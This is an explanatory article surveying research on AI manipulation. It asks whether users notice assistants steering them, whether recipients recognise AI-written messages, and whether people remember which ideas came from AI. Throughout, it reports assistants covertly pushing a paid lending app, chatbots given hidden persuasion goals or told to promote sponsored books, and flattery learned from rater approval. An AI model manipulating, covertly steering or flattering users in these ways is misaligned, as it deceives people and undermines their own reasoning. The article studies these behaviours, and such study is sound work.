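# Can people tell when an AI assistant is manipulating them?

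## What counts as manipulation, and what would noticing it involve?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and write text in conversation. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text from vast collections of human writing. People use them to draft messages, compare products and get advice on personal decisions, which gives the assistants some influence over what people say, believe or choose. Philosophers and computer scientists have asked when such influence amounts to manipulation, and whether users can tell.

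Most of the problem appears in an ordinary exchange. Nadia's brother asks her for a second loan and is hurt that she ignored his last message. She pastes his message into an assistant and asks how to reply. The assistant drafts a kind refusal and advises her to point him to a particular lending app. Nadia changes two words, sends the draft and feels she handled it well. She does not know that the lending company pays for such mentions.

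Noticing manipulation in Nadia's case involves judging whether AI was involved, whether it was pushing towards something, and whether it changed what she thought or did. Nadia knows that AI was involved, though her brother may not. She has missed the push towards the lending app. It is harder to say whether the assistant changed her decision, because she might have refused the loan anyway. A more suspicious user could spot the paid mention at once and still wrongly think it had no effect on her. Evidence that people can recognise machine-written text is therefore of little use in judging whether they recognise manipulation.

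### Kinds of influence

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Any attempt to change what someone believes or does, by good reasons or by other means | The assistant urges Nadia to refuse the loan |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion through facts and reasons that the person can weigh | It points out that her brother still owes her the first loan |
| Nudge | A change in how options appear that steers choice without removing any option | A refusal appears first, ready to send, with a draft agreeing to the loan below it |
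| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief | Her brother invents a medical bill |
| Coercion | Restricting a person's options until only one is reasonable | Her brother threatens to reveal a secret unless she pays |
| Manipulation | Influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning | Whenever Nadia hesitates, the assistant tells her that only a weak person gives in twice |

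Researchers at Google DeepMind use similar meanings. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as a form of persuasion, and deception as a form of manipulation. Other writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, which makes it the opposite of manipulation. Lawyers also use the term "undue influence" for improper pressure or abuse of trust that makes a person's consent not truly their own.

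Manipulation does not require a false statement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by mentioning real recent crashes. An appeal to emotion is not always manipulation, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) notes that few people would call graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking clear cases of manipulation, even though they work on emotion and may add no new information.

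People disagree most about whether nudges are manipulative. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, the philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps people stop and think. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting healthy food at eye level, because the placement influences them without their awareness, though they add that the benefit may still justify it.

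### Must manipulation be hidden?

The cafeteria example depends on the theory of Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying. They reason that people can take account of influences they know about. If Nadia knows that a lending company is paying for the advice, for example, she can discount it. On their view, manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion because it is hidden, while the other two happen in the open.

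The guilt trip is the obvious difficulty. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows a case in which a father, Mike, does not want his daughter Janice to visit New York. He conceals nothing, but all weekend he tells her how sick with fear her parents will be, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk also describes Zaire, a marketing expert who sees more and more online advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She knows exactly how and why the advertisements target her, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

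In such cases, Susser and colleagues suspect that the influencer usually tried to hide the tactic and failed, so the manipulation was attempted but did not succeed. Klenk replies that this makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, then on their view there was no manipulation, although the salesman did the same thing either way. Klenk also worries that if people can prevent manipulation by seeing through it, governments will find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the manipulators.

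Some philosophers keep the hiddenness requirement but apply it to the intention behind the influence rather than to the influence itself. Nadia, for example, may see that the assistant favours an app without seeing why. This version fits the paid mention, but not every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone and makes the intention plain. Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation must be hidden, but for a different reason. They argue that a person who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. Janice's case is a problem for this argument too, because they define coercion as narrowing someone's acceptable choices to one, and Mike leaves his daughter free to travel.

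Theories that allow for open manipulation need another way to identify it. Klenk identifies it by carelessness: a manipulator picks a method because it works and does not care whether it shows the other person any reason to comply. Klenk's later *Rethinking Manipulation* replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because the first word suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. The philosopher Robert Noggle, whose 2025 theory is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, while pressure induces a person to act against their own better judgement, as when someone gives in to nagging while still thinking it unwise. Klenk accepts that his theory would count a great deal of ordinary selling as manipulation, and critics of Noggle doubt that all manipulative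 pressure works through weakness of will.

The choice of theory changes what "can people tell?" means. On Susser and colleagues' view, people can't notice successful manipulation while it is happening, though they may find out afterwards. An experimenter who questions people straight after a conversation would then be counting failed attempts, and a high detection rate would mean little manipulation had occurred. If manipulation can be open, people might notice it and give in anyway, and only measurement can show how often they do.

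For an empirical inquiry, it seems better to measure hiddenness than to make it part of the definition of manipulation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) roughly agree in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. They argue that more covert influence is on average more manipulative, so covertness is a useful proxy, but that it fails for guilt trips. A recent experiment shows the problem with including hiddenness in the definition. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. When they piloted their manipulative chatbot on twelve people, its tactics were often so overt that participants recognised the intent on their own, so the researchers made it subtler for the main study. Any detection rate partly reflects how subtle researchers choose to make the manipulation.

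The same pilot suggests that noticing comes in degrees. One participant, whose screen showed labels naming the chatbot's tactics, described having "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." This would count as full detection on a yes-or-no question, even though the participant had recognised the push but not the means.

### Does an AI system need intent?

Many definitions of manipulation between people require an intention, and it is not clear that a language model has any. The requirement may be too strict even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that someone can be manipulative if they aim to get their way and are reckless about how they do it. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who showers inattentive relatives with extravagant gifts. Joan seems to be manipulating them into feeling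 guilty without consciously intending to.

Carroll and colleagues propose a definition of intent for machines that makes no claim about consciousness. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One way to test for this is to change the consequences of the behaviour. Suppose recommending the lending app no longer earned the assistant any reward in training. If the assistant switched to whatever tactic now earned reward, its earlier behaviour would look like part of a plan. If it kept recommending the app, the recommendation may have been a habit picked up from its training text. Researchers have not agreed on how to run such tests on language models, or on how much planning should count as intent.

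Manipulative behaviour can arise without such an instruction from a designer. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Language models learn from novels, advertisements and arguments in which people manipulate each other, and may reproduce that manipulation. Developers also train models to produce answers that human raters approve of, and flattery or an air of authority can win approval, just as accuracy can. An assistant might therefore tell Nadia that she is a wonderfully patient sister because earlier raters liked that sort of remark, even if the company didn't want it to.

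To describe a case like this, philosophers can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that machines manipulate at all. They can also say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame designers for taking too little care. Klenk would ask whether anything in the process selected the remark because it would show Nadia a reason. He also doubts that machines can aim to reveal reasons, but he supports this with a 2018 book on machines' poor grasp of causation, which is weak evidence about current models. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) adds the product's purpose, the user's intention and the system's foreseeable effects as grounds for attributing intent.

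A user can usually set this dispute aside. To judge whether an assistant was pushing her, Nadia needs to know whether its advice systematically favoured one outcome for reasons other than her own. But she sees only one conversation, and the pattern may show only across thousands, where an auditor could find the same app coming up in the advice whatever the family quarrel was about.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

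Suppose the assistant frightened Nadia into refusing the loan, and refusing was good for her. Akbulut and colleagues would say she suffered process harm, because the assistant undermined her ability to reason about the decision, but no outcome harm, because the result did not work against her interests. Honest advice can leave her reasoning intact and still lead to a bad result, as it would if she weighed sound reasons and refused a loan that would have saved her brother's business.

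Process harm and outcome harm need to be measured separately. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, Akbulut and colleagues had people discuss public policy, finance or health with a language model that had a covert goal. They measured process harm by counting how often the model used manipulative tactics, both when it was told to use them and when it was given only the goal. They measured outcome harm by comparing changes in belief and behaviour with those in a control group that read information cards. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. A model may therefore use many manipulative tactics without effect, and someone who spots them can't tell from that alone whether they worked.

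The outcome measure is limited because it counts every change of mind, including changes that came from good arguments. Its designers acknowledge this and call it "persuasive efficacy" for that reason. Researchers also dispute whether process harm always reduces people's autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply to Susser and colleagues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that any loss of autonomy must be shown empirically.

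### How researchers measure noticing

The simplest way to find out whether people noticed manipulation is to ask them. Carroll and colleagues warn that the question can influence the answer, because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. A participant who noticed nothing may still say yes when asked whether the chatbot was biased.

A stricter method is to ask people for specifics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, and in one condition they instructed the chatbot to persuade people to pick those. Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and those who said yes named the products they thought the system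 had favoured. Each person's score was the share of named products that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had reported no bias.

In that condition, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and they correctly identified the products 80.1% of the time. Multiplying the two gives the overall detection score of 17.9%. The score is low mainly because most people noticed no bias, rather than because people noticed bias but misidentified the products.

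Even a precise detection rate has to be compared with the false alarm rate, the share of people who report influence when nobody tried to influence them. In a hypothetical experiment, 100 people talk to an assistant that favours one brand and another 100 talk to a neutral one. Forty people in the first group say the assistant pushed them. If 38 people in the neutral group say the same, the 40% detection rate reflects little more than a general suspicion of chatbots. If only 4 do, people can tell the two assistants apart, although they miss most of the pushing.

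The difference grows when pushing is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in every 1,000 contain a push, and users again report 40 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, they also report 342 of the 900 harmless conversations, so only about one report in ten is correct, which is about what they would achieve by reporting conversations at random. With a false-alarm rate of 4%, they report 36 harmless conversations, and just over half of their reports are correct.

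Every condition in the book experiment contained some promotion, so none gives a true false-alarm rate. The search page, which only ranked sponsored titles higher, comes closest. Its detection score was 2.9%, and the users who reported bias named sponsored products 24.4% of the time, which Salvi and colleagues describe as near chance. Dividing 2.9% by 24.4% implies that about 12% of search users reported bias, and many of them were probably guessing. Some of the 22.3% who reported bias in the chatbot condition may also have been guessing, but their much higher accuracy suggests that most were not.

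None of these methods shows whether the assistant changed a person's views. To measure that, researchers compare the attitude shift, the change in people's stated views, with the shift in a control group. Suppose Nadia's willingness to lend falls from 60 to 40 on a 100-point scale, while people who thought about a similar request without an assistant fell by 5 points on average. The comparison gives an average effect for a group of people like her, but it can't establish what Nadia would have decided alone. If she says the assistant made no difference, she may be right. An experiment can show only that too many people say this for all of them to be right.

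## When an assistant writes or answers for someone, who is speaking?

Nadia's brother receives a kind refusal under her name. He doesn't know that an assistant wrote all but two words of it and came up with the advice about a lending app. He reads it as he reads all her messages, to learn what she has decided and how she feels about him.

His situation is an example of AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines this as communication between people in which a computational agent works on behalf of one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve that person's goals. The definition covers the message Nadia sends her brother but not her own conversation with the assistant, because the assistant doesn't represent another person there.

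Hancock and colleagues compare such systems along five dimensions: how much the AI changes a message (magnitude), how far it can act without the sender's supervision (autonomy), the medium, the goal for which it optimises messages (making the sender seem trustworthy, for example), and whether it serves the sender or the recipient. Magnitude and autonomy matter most to Nadia's brother, because they determine how much of the wording is hers and whether she had a chance to read it before he did.

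| Form | Magnitude | Autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Low | Low | The assistant fixes two typos in Nadia's refusal |
| Suggested reply | Low to high | Low | She taps "Sorry, not this month" on a list of three replies |
| Rewriting | Medium | Low | She writes a blunt refusal and asks the assistant to soften it |
| Drafting | High | Low | She pastes in her brother's message and sends the draft almost unchanged |
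| Silent adjustment | Low | High | Software makes her look friendlier on a video call without telling her |
| Unsupervised reply | High | High | The assistant answers her brother while she is asleep |

Researchers classify some of these forms differently. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues, 2025) counts Gmail's suggested replies as high in magnitude because the machine chooses every word, even though the replies are short. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewriting that restyles what a person wrote from rewriting that adds an idea the person never had. The lending app is an added idea, even though Nadia approved the message it appears in.

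Low autonomy means only that the sender could have checked the message. *Who Wrote this?* (Wenker, 2023) argues that time pressure and complacency can leave people with much less control over suggested replies than they appear to have. It says that when a user taps a suggested reply, the recipient is effectively talking to an AI that impersonates the user. This seems too strong when the user reads a six-word reply and means it, but people also leave longer texts mostly unchanged. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study of political writing, 1,501 British adults received AI-generated paragraphs and instructions to edit them until they reflected their own opinions. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and mostly made small changes.

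### Can recipients recognise AI writing?

The best-known early evidence predates ChatGPT. For *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and holiday-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants correctly identified whether a person or a language model had written the text only 50 to 52% of the time. Accuracy was about the same when participants were paid for correct answers (51.6%) or told after each judgment whether they were right (51.2%).

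The participants tended to agree with each other, so they were not guessing at random. They shared mistaken ideas about how machines write. For example, they were more likely to attribute a text to AI if it had grammatical problems, although such texts were more often written by humans. They also took family topics and the word "I" as signs of a human author, though neither reliably indicated the source. Other people, who were asked only whether the texts were nonsensical or repetitive, gave answers that would have identified the source 58.8% of the time. This suggests the texts contained some useful clues, but the participants weighed them against misleading ones.

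Jakesch and colleagues then used these mistakes to select AI-generated self-descriptions that people would take for human. Participants judged 65.7% of the selected texts to be human, compared with 51.7% of the texts people had written. A company that wanted its assistant's messages to pass as personal could use the same method without making the model more capable.

Experience using AI for writing seems to correct these mistakes. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by a person or by AI. On the first 60 articles, the four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged about 57% of the AI articles, but also about 52% of the human ones. The five who often did flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and about 3% of the human ones. Over 300 articles, the majority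 vote of these five was wrong only once, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the AI articles or instructed the model to make them sound human.

Nine people are too few to show how common this skill is. It can also fail without warning. One of the five experts caught every article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 16.7% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro and none that o1-pro had written to sound human. The inexperienced readers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5, so someone like Nadia's brother would have little way of knowing which group he belonged to.

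Knowing a subject well doesn't make up for a lack of experience with AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers judged excerpts of academic writing. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers rated human and machine news items as almost equally likely to be machine-written. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgments, but declined after about 30, when they increasingly called items fake. Practice may therefore help until fatigue sets in.

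In all of these experiments, each text was written by either a person or a machine. Joos and colleagues studied the more ordinary case in which a person writes something and an AI model refines it. They had two models rewrite each of six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 with four different prompts. Each of 214 participants read one original and three rewritten posts, and later said whether they thought a human had written each post entirely without AI. They were right in 49.1% of judgments, wrong in 37.7% and undecided in the rest, which the researchers describe as near chance.

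That summary slightly understates what the readers could do. Three-quarters of the posts were rewritten, so a participant who called every post AI-altered would have scored 75% without any skill. Comparing detections with false alarms is more informative. Readers flagged 43.0% of the rewritten posts and 22.4% of the originals (48 out of 214), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they assumed human authorship when in doubt, and so missed most of the rewriting. They were also asked directly whether AI had altered the posts. People scrolling through a feed have no such prompt, and Joos and colleagues think real detection rates are probably lower.

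One of the four prompts told the model to make the post "not sound like AI". Readers flagged 44.6% of these posts, compared with 38.7% of those the model had only refined. They flagged the most posts, 48.6%, when the prompt told the model to add an idea that was not in the original, but rated these posts about a quarter of a point more trustworthy on a five-point scale than the refined ones. Nobody had checked whether the added ideas were true, and readers could not know which sentences contained them. Nadia's brother is in the same position with the lending app.

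### What a message reveals about its sender

These readers were strangers to the writers. A brother has years of messages to compare with the new one, and might notice that his sister's usual phrases are missing. Malik and Awan have measured how much of a writer's style is left after AI rewriting, although they used software as the reader. In Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, the measure is

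idiolect erasure rate = attribution accuracy on original messages − attribution accuracy on rewritten messages

An idiolect is one person's characteristic way of using language, including word choice, rhythm and punctuation. The researchers gave an attribution program samples of each author's writing, then tested whether it could identify who wrote new messages before and after an assistant rewrote them for clarity and professionalism.

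| Type of writing | Chance | Original | Rewritten | Erasure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs, 50 authors | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% | 66.5 |
| Work email, 20 authors | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% | 52.5 |
| News articles, 25 authors | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 |

Rewriting had almost no effect on how well the program identified the journalists, because each covered a fixed subject, which identified them whatever the style. Correcting grammar had a much smaller effect than rewriting, and lowered identification on the blogs by about 15 points. Rewriting removed most of what identified the author even when the assistant was told to preserve the author's voice. With 20 blog authors, the program identified all of them from eight original messages each, but only about half from rewritten messages, however many it read. Malik and Awan mainly used a small open model as the assistant,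 but found similar losses with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

A brother might still succeed where a program failed, because he knows what Nadia finds funny and how she has refused him before. Malik and Awan say they did not measure human recognition. But their result shows that much of the stylistic evidence is gone, so he would have to rely on content and shared history.

Readers form an impression of a writer from the text, and AI changes that impression in fairly consistent ways. Röttger and colleagues had the same people write political opinions with and without AI, then asked 10,017 readers to judge the writers without knowing which texts involved AI. With AI, the writers seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry, and their political opinions seemed 4.5 points more extreme. The odds that readers put a writer in a higher education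 category were 5.3 times as great. These shifts were about half as large, but still clear, when the model worked from the writer's own full paragraph instead of bullet points or a rating.

Apparent confidence rose most, by 18.3 points, for people whose own writing sounded unconfident, and by only 2.6 points for those who already sounded confident. If private messages work similarly, a hesitant refusal may read much like a firm one after rewriting, and Nadia's brother could take her decision as final when she was still wavering.

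### What recipients gain

Some people use AI to hide these signals. In the same experiment, the odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high with AI help. Someone writing in a second language may want readers to attend to the argument instead of the grammar, and a clearer message helps the reader too. The participants, a representative sample of British adults, generally welcomed the idea of seeming clearer but disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. Röttger and colleagues did not test whether AI help led to better treatment for second-language writers, so their study supports the claim that AI hides these signals more than the claim that hiding them benefits the writer.

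AI can also make disagreements less hostile. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Argyle and others in which a language model suggested more polite rephrasings that acknowledged the other person's view. Conversation partners rated the political discussions as better, and the suggestions did not systematically change people's policy positions. So a recipient can benefit from AI mediation without being pushed towards an opinion.

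Huq and colleagues tested the effect on whole groups. In 80 online sessions, 711 Americans discussed a controversial topic in groups of three or four and could move between groups. Some received AI suggestions based only on their own stance, and they kept clustering with people of similar opinions about as much as before. Others received suggestions that took account of the rest of the group's views. Their discussions became more positive and they clustered less, even though many participants used few or none of the suggestions.

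Instructing people to communicate in this considerate way, without AI help, had no detectable effect on clustering. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI's help at the moment of writing mattered. The comparison is imperfect because they ran the instruction-only version as a separate experiment in 2026, after the main one in 2025. A more pleasant discussion also doesn't show that participants understood each other better. Suggestions that smooth over a disagreement could leave people with a poorer idea of how strongly others feel.

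### Suspicion, disclosure and trust

AI help does not seem to reduce trust in the sender as long as recipients don't suspect it. Joos and colleagues found a negligible difference of 0.016 points between rewritten and original posts on a five-point trust scale. In further tests with 8,798 readers, Röttger and colleagues found that people trusted AI-assisted writers more and were more easily persuaded by AI writing when the AI distorted more.

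Suspecting that someone used AI to write a text can lower trust in that person, even when the suspicion is wrong. In 2019, Jakesch and others showed people Airbnb host profiles that humans had written without AI. Participants who believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing put less trust in the hosts they thought had used AI. Participants who believed AI had written all the profiles did not trust the hosts less. The researchers named this pattern the "Replicant Effect". It suggests that people penalise a sender for using AI when they think others made the effort to write for themselves.

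Most people who write to each other will soon be in that mixed situation, and some are already suspected of being AI. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with a crisis helpline in India whose counsellors were all human. Using a language model, they found 1,157 clients who suspected they were talking to AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Suspicion often followed when counsellors failed to answer a question directly, repeated themselves, sounded impersonal or took a long time to reply. Overworked people do all of these things, and some of the responses may have come from standard safety scripts.

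Practically all of these suspicions were false alarms, though a few counsellors may have secretly used AI against the helpline's rules. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automated messages that opened many conversations. Of the 975 clients whom counsellors reassured, 54.8% became less suspicious and another 27.6% moved on. When counsellors changed the subject instead, about half the clients kept pressing, grew frustrated or left. Reassurance worked because clients believed it, but a chatbot could have typed the same sentence, and clients would have had no better way to check it.

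The evidence on how disclosing AI use affects trust is mixed. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) cites experiments in which disclosure lowered trust in the sender, because recipients took AI use as a sign of low effort and insincerity. But Joos and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Li and Yang in which an "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on how credible people found a text. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), disclosure increased trust among machine-learning experts who read research summaries. Many of these experts already believed that authors should disclose AI use, so they may have rewarded the honesty.

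These results are compatible if people learn different things from disclosure in different relationships. A reader of a research summary mainly wants to know whether it is accurate, and may not mind who phrased it. Nadia's brother wants to know whether his sister took his request seriously. Farooq and colleagues interviewed 18 teachers, administrators and a student in Pakistan, who similarly treated disclosure as information about whether the teacher had reviewed the work. Several government-school teachers would not let AI mark quizzes, even with an answer key, because students expected to see signs of the teacher's own effort. The study is small, but it helps explain why "AI helped with this" can sound either conscientious or careless.

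### Who gets the blame?

Knowing that AI was involved can also protect the sender from blame. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*, Hohenstein and Jung had pairs of people hold task-oriented conversations, with or without AI-suggested replies. Hancock and colleagues report that when a conversation went badly, participants held their partner significantly less responsible if it had included suggested replies. The suggestions also increased people's trust in their partners. Huq and colleagues think this may be because the suggestions contained more positive language.

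A crumple zone is the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The researcher Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. In Hohenstein and Jung's study, the roles were reversed: the AI took blame that would otherwise have fallen on the human partner, even though the AI had little autonomy and the partner had chosen which suggestions to send.

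The shift probably depends on how much the AI contributes. Hancock and colleagues note that readers have continued to blame writers, not the spellchecker, for spelling mistakes. The shift must also depend on whether the recipient knows about the AI. If the lending app turns out to charge ruinous interest, Nadia's brother will blame her for the advice. If he learns that an assistant suggested it, he may blame her less but resent that she let a machine answer him. A sender may therefore escape blame and still lose trust, and legal responsibility is a separate question.

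### When nobody reviews the reply

When an assistant answers without supervision, the supposed sender may not know about the conversation. Hancock and colleagues foresaw automated birthday wishes, appointment scheduling and online dating conversations, and political candidates using bots to talk to many voters at once. By 2025, Aoyama and colleagues still found little research on systems that make extensive changes to messages (high magnitude) with little supervision (high autonomy).

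In their own prototype, Alice chats with an agent that stands in for Bob, while Bob chats with one that stands in for Alice. The agents pass information between the two people, who never message each other directly. If Alice mentions that she went to the cinema, Bob's agent can bring it up later, in different words and at a time it selects. The designers can also instruct the agents to leave things out. In one proposed use, two people with opposing political views argue through agents that pass on their main points but omit their emotional outbursts. If Alice and Bob argued this way, Bob would know that he was talking to an agent but not that Alice was furious.

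Aoyama and colleagues present this as a design and did not measure what users understood. The experiments on supervised writing suggest that an experienced user might recognise a fully generated reply more easily than a lightly rewritten one. But a user who recognises AI text still can't tell how much autonomy the AI had, because the words could be identical whether or not Nadia approved them.

Who is speaking matters most when a message does more than convey information. Suppose a man asks his sister whether they can talk about a loan on Thursday, and her assistant agrees on her behalf. He now believes she has made a promise, but she doesn't know he asked. If she misses the call, he will probably conclude that she is avoiding him. Labeling the reply as AI-written would prevent this misunderstanding only if the label also showed whether she had seen it.

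## Do people know which words, ideas and decisions were their own?

Nadia's brother had only the finished message to judge by, whereas Nadia read the assistant's draft, changed two words and pressed send. She seems well placed to say how much of the message is hers, though "hers" can mean several things and her answer may be different for each.

| Term | Meaning | Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | The feeling of being the one who controls an action and its result | She feels in charge, because nothing went out until she pressed send |
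| Psychological ownership | The feeling that a text, idea or decision is "mine", whoever produced it | The refusal is smoother than anything she writes, and doesn't feel like hers |
| Declared authorship | The author a person names to others | She sends the message under her own name |
| Source memory | Memory for where an idea or sentence came from | A month later, she believes she thought of the lending app herself |

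Nadia can be wrong about where the idea of the lending app came from, though she can hardly be wrong about whether the refusal feels like hers. Mistaking the source of the idea could make her easier to manipulate. If she learns that the lender pays for mentions, she can't discount the advice unless she remembers that the assistant gave it.

### The AI ghostwriter effect

People often put their names to text they don't regard as theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people pretended to be visiting New York and uploaded four postcards to a blog-style website. They wrote one postcard themselves and got the other three from GPT-3, an early large language model. They could change up to 30 words of one, chose another from three finished versions, and were given the last one finished. They could enter anything in the website's author field. Later they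 marked on a scale whether each text should belong to them or to the AI.

On average, participants said the AI postcards belonged more to the AI, whichever of the three methods they had used. But for each method, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author or co-author. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. Seventeen participants thought labelling AI-assisted text should not be compulsory. Some called the AI just a tool, and one feared that friends would take offence if they thought the sender "couldn't be bothered" to write.

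The mismatch may be smaller than it looks. People usually sign a postcard to show who is sending it, not to claim that they chose the words. The researchers used a public website partly to weaken such social expectations, but participants may still have signed out of habit. The ownership question also asked who the text *should* belong to, so some answers may express a view about fairness instead of a feeling of ownership.

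In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about one recent task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Some respondents were reluctant to mention AI even for work they were proud of, because they expected others to assume that it had done everything. People's silence about AI is therefore weak evidence that they have deceived themselves. Draxler's participants also didn't mention the AI, though they generally knew which postcards it had written.

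### Why control and ownership come apart

Writers who feel more in control generally feel more ownership, and the postcard experiment found a modest link between the two. Participants felt more in control when they edited a draft than when they received a finished postcard, but editing did not significantly change who they thought should own the text.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, found that writers can feel less ownership of a text when AI helps, even if they have a great deal of control. Their 176 participants wrote an email unaided, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI writing coach. The software offered one sentence at a time, only on request, and kept it grey until the writer accepted it. Participants rated their ownership about 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the email on a seven-point scale, and 0.85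 points lower for the cover letter. The work also felt easier with AI. Each condition used a different kind of document, so part of the drop may have occurred because people feel less attached to proposals and cover letters than to emails.

Half the participants received suggestions adapted to a sample of their own writing. Their sense of ownership was about 0.43 points higher than that of the other participants, even though the AI wrote about five percentage points more of their text. So an assistant that imitates its user can make a text feel more like the user's own while writing more of it. Draxler and colleagues found no such effect, but their study had only 30 participants, and its results favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by a factor of only about 2.4.

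In the survey by Wei and colleagues, some people felt strong ownership of work they had little skill to do themselves. Only 42% of respondents said that, without AI, they could definitely have done the task they felt was theirs, compared with 63% for the task they didn't feel was theirs. Two respondents who couldn't illustrate their own stories used AI to illustrate a children's book and a graphic novel, and felt that the results were theirs because the vision was. People tended not to feel ownership of routine emails and formatting, which they could easily have done alone, or of work they couldn't understand, such as computer code. The percentages may not hold more widely, because only 52 people completed the survey, most were heavy AI users, and the researchers recruited mainly through their own networks.

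These results make more sense if people can feel that only some aspects of a text are their own. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025), an interview study of 18 writers, distinguishes ownership based on style, on concept and on effort. Nadia might feel that the decision to refuse was hers but the phrasing wasn't, and that she put in too little effort to take credit for either. Professional writers seem to care especially about effort and process. The 19 interviewed for *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) associated authenticity largely with the experience of writing, but the study's 30 keen readers couldn't distinguish the AI-assisted passages from the writers' solo work.

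### What people remember a week later

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of source memory in *The AI Memory Gap*. They recruited 184 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States, three-quarters of whom used AI at least several times a week. Each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants listed five ideas, each in one to three keywords, and then wrote a sentence explaining each idea.

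Participants worked alone for half the ideas and half the sentences. For the rest, they used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They had to paste in its text, which they could shorten but not add to. Every participant therefore produced sentences in four ways: entirely alone, entirely with AI, from an AI idea they wrote up themselves, and from their own idea that the AI wrote up.

About six days later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how confident they were. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the second session would test their memory. The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates of how often people answered correctly.

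| Source of the idea | Writer of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

AI use also made people somewhat less likely to remember working on a sentence at all. They recognised about 98% of the sentences they had produced entirely alone and 88% of those produced entirely with AI.

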